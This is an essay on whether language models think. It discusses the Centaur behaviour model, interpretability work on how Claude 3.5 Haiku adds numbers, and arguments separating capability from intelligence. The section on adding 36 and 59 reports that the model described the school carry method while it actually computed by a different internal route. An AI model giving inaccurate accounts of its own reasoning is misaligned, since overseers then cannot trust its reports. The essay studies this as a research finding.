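Centaur did best with the original text, so it used some of the information in it. But on two tasks it could beat specialised models without information on what the choices were about, presumably because people's choices follow habits such as repeating or alternating. Beating those models is therefore weak evidence that Centaur understands the task.

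The false instruction is a less convincing test. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the instruction would always answer J. But Centaur was meant to predict what a person would do, and the record showed that person pressing both keys. A psychologist reading the record would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction and would expect them to keep pressing both.

Even perfect predictions would leave the larger question open. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that someone comparing only outputs could rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equal. Sailors could likewise predict tides from tables long before Isaac Newton explained them. Such tables are still useful, and Centaur may also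 be useful to psychologists by showing them which human choices their theories fail to predict.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes examine the mechanism directly. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out any steps. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that were easier to interpret, worked out how those parts affected one another, and checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

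For 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The model's explanation of how it had done the sum was the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's writing. It had learned to add in a separate process, through whatever changes to its weights gave correct predictions. Getting the same result as a person therefore didn't mean it had used the same method, and its explanation didn't reveal the difference.

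The same problem could affect the ConceptARC study, which relied on rules that the models stated. The rule agreed with the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. That offers some protection, but a rule can agree with an answer without being how the model reached it, as the school method does with 95.

People misreport their reasoning too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at most about a quarter of the time. Many who missed it gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. False explanations are therefore a good reason not to rely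 on a system's explanations as evidence of how it thinks, but they don't show that it can't think.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that even a very long list of successes wouldn't establish intelligence. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and with little effort, using ideas that are easy to adapt to new problems.
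2. A system can succeed at many tasks by having many separate mechanisms, as a calculator does.
3. Developers have trained LLMs for success on ever more tasks, using enormous networks.
4. So their success shows capability, and their intelligence remains unproven.

Their model of intelligence is a mathematician who does "more with less". The inverse square law, for example, is one compact idea that physicists have applied to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator has efficient methods for many functions but can't draw an analogy between them.

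The first premise resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, but on Legg and Hutter's, a system that achieved goals in a wide enough range of environments would be intelligent even if it did so wastefully. It is still useful to distinguish a system that adapts a few general ideas from one that needs a separate mechanism for each problem, because the first should cope better with a new problem.

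There is now some evidence that LLMs reuse ideas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the part of the network that handled 6 + 9 also became active when the model was working out the year of a journal volume, although the text didn't mention addition. Among the 2026 proofs, the Aaronson–Ambainis proof joins several existing lines of work, much as Krakauer and colleagues say a mathematician does. The 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks more like doing more with more, though that could change if someone finds a shorter version.

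Krakauer and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that it takes an enormously complicated diagram to describe how a model produces even a simple answer. But a diagram of every neuron involved when a person adds 36 and 59 would be enormous too. Psychologists avoid such diagrams by describing people in terms of beliefs and aims, and Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that an equally compact description is true of LLMs. The internal grouping of puzzles by operation is a small piece of that evidence.

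Many people reply that human thinking is also full of shortcuts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. This rebuts the argument that a system that takes shortcuts can't be intelligent, but it doesn't show that machines take the *same* shortcuts, which matters when designing tests. Teachers know which mistakes children tend to make in subtraction and can write a test that reveals them. A test written for human mistakes may not reveal that a model has learned to use the code numbers of colours.

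How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) argues that a model of human reasoning must reproduce people's biases and errors as well as their accuracy. An engineer who wants a bridge design checked doesn't want those errors. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August article in *Science* arguing that the old ideal of human-like intelligence still has too much influence on how people judge AI. The engineer can ignore that ideal, but still needs to know whether the machine's checks will work on a bridge unlike any in its training data.
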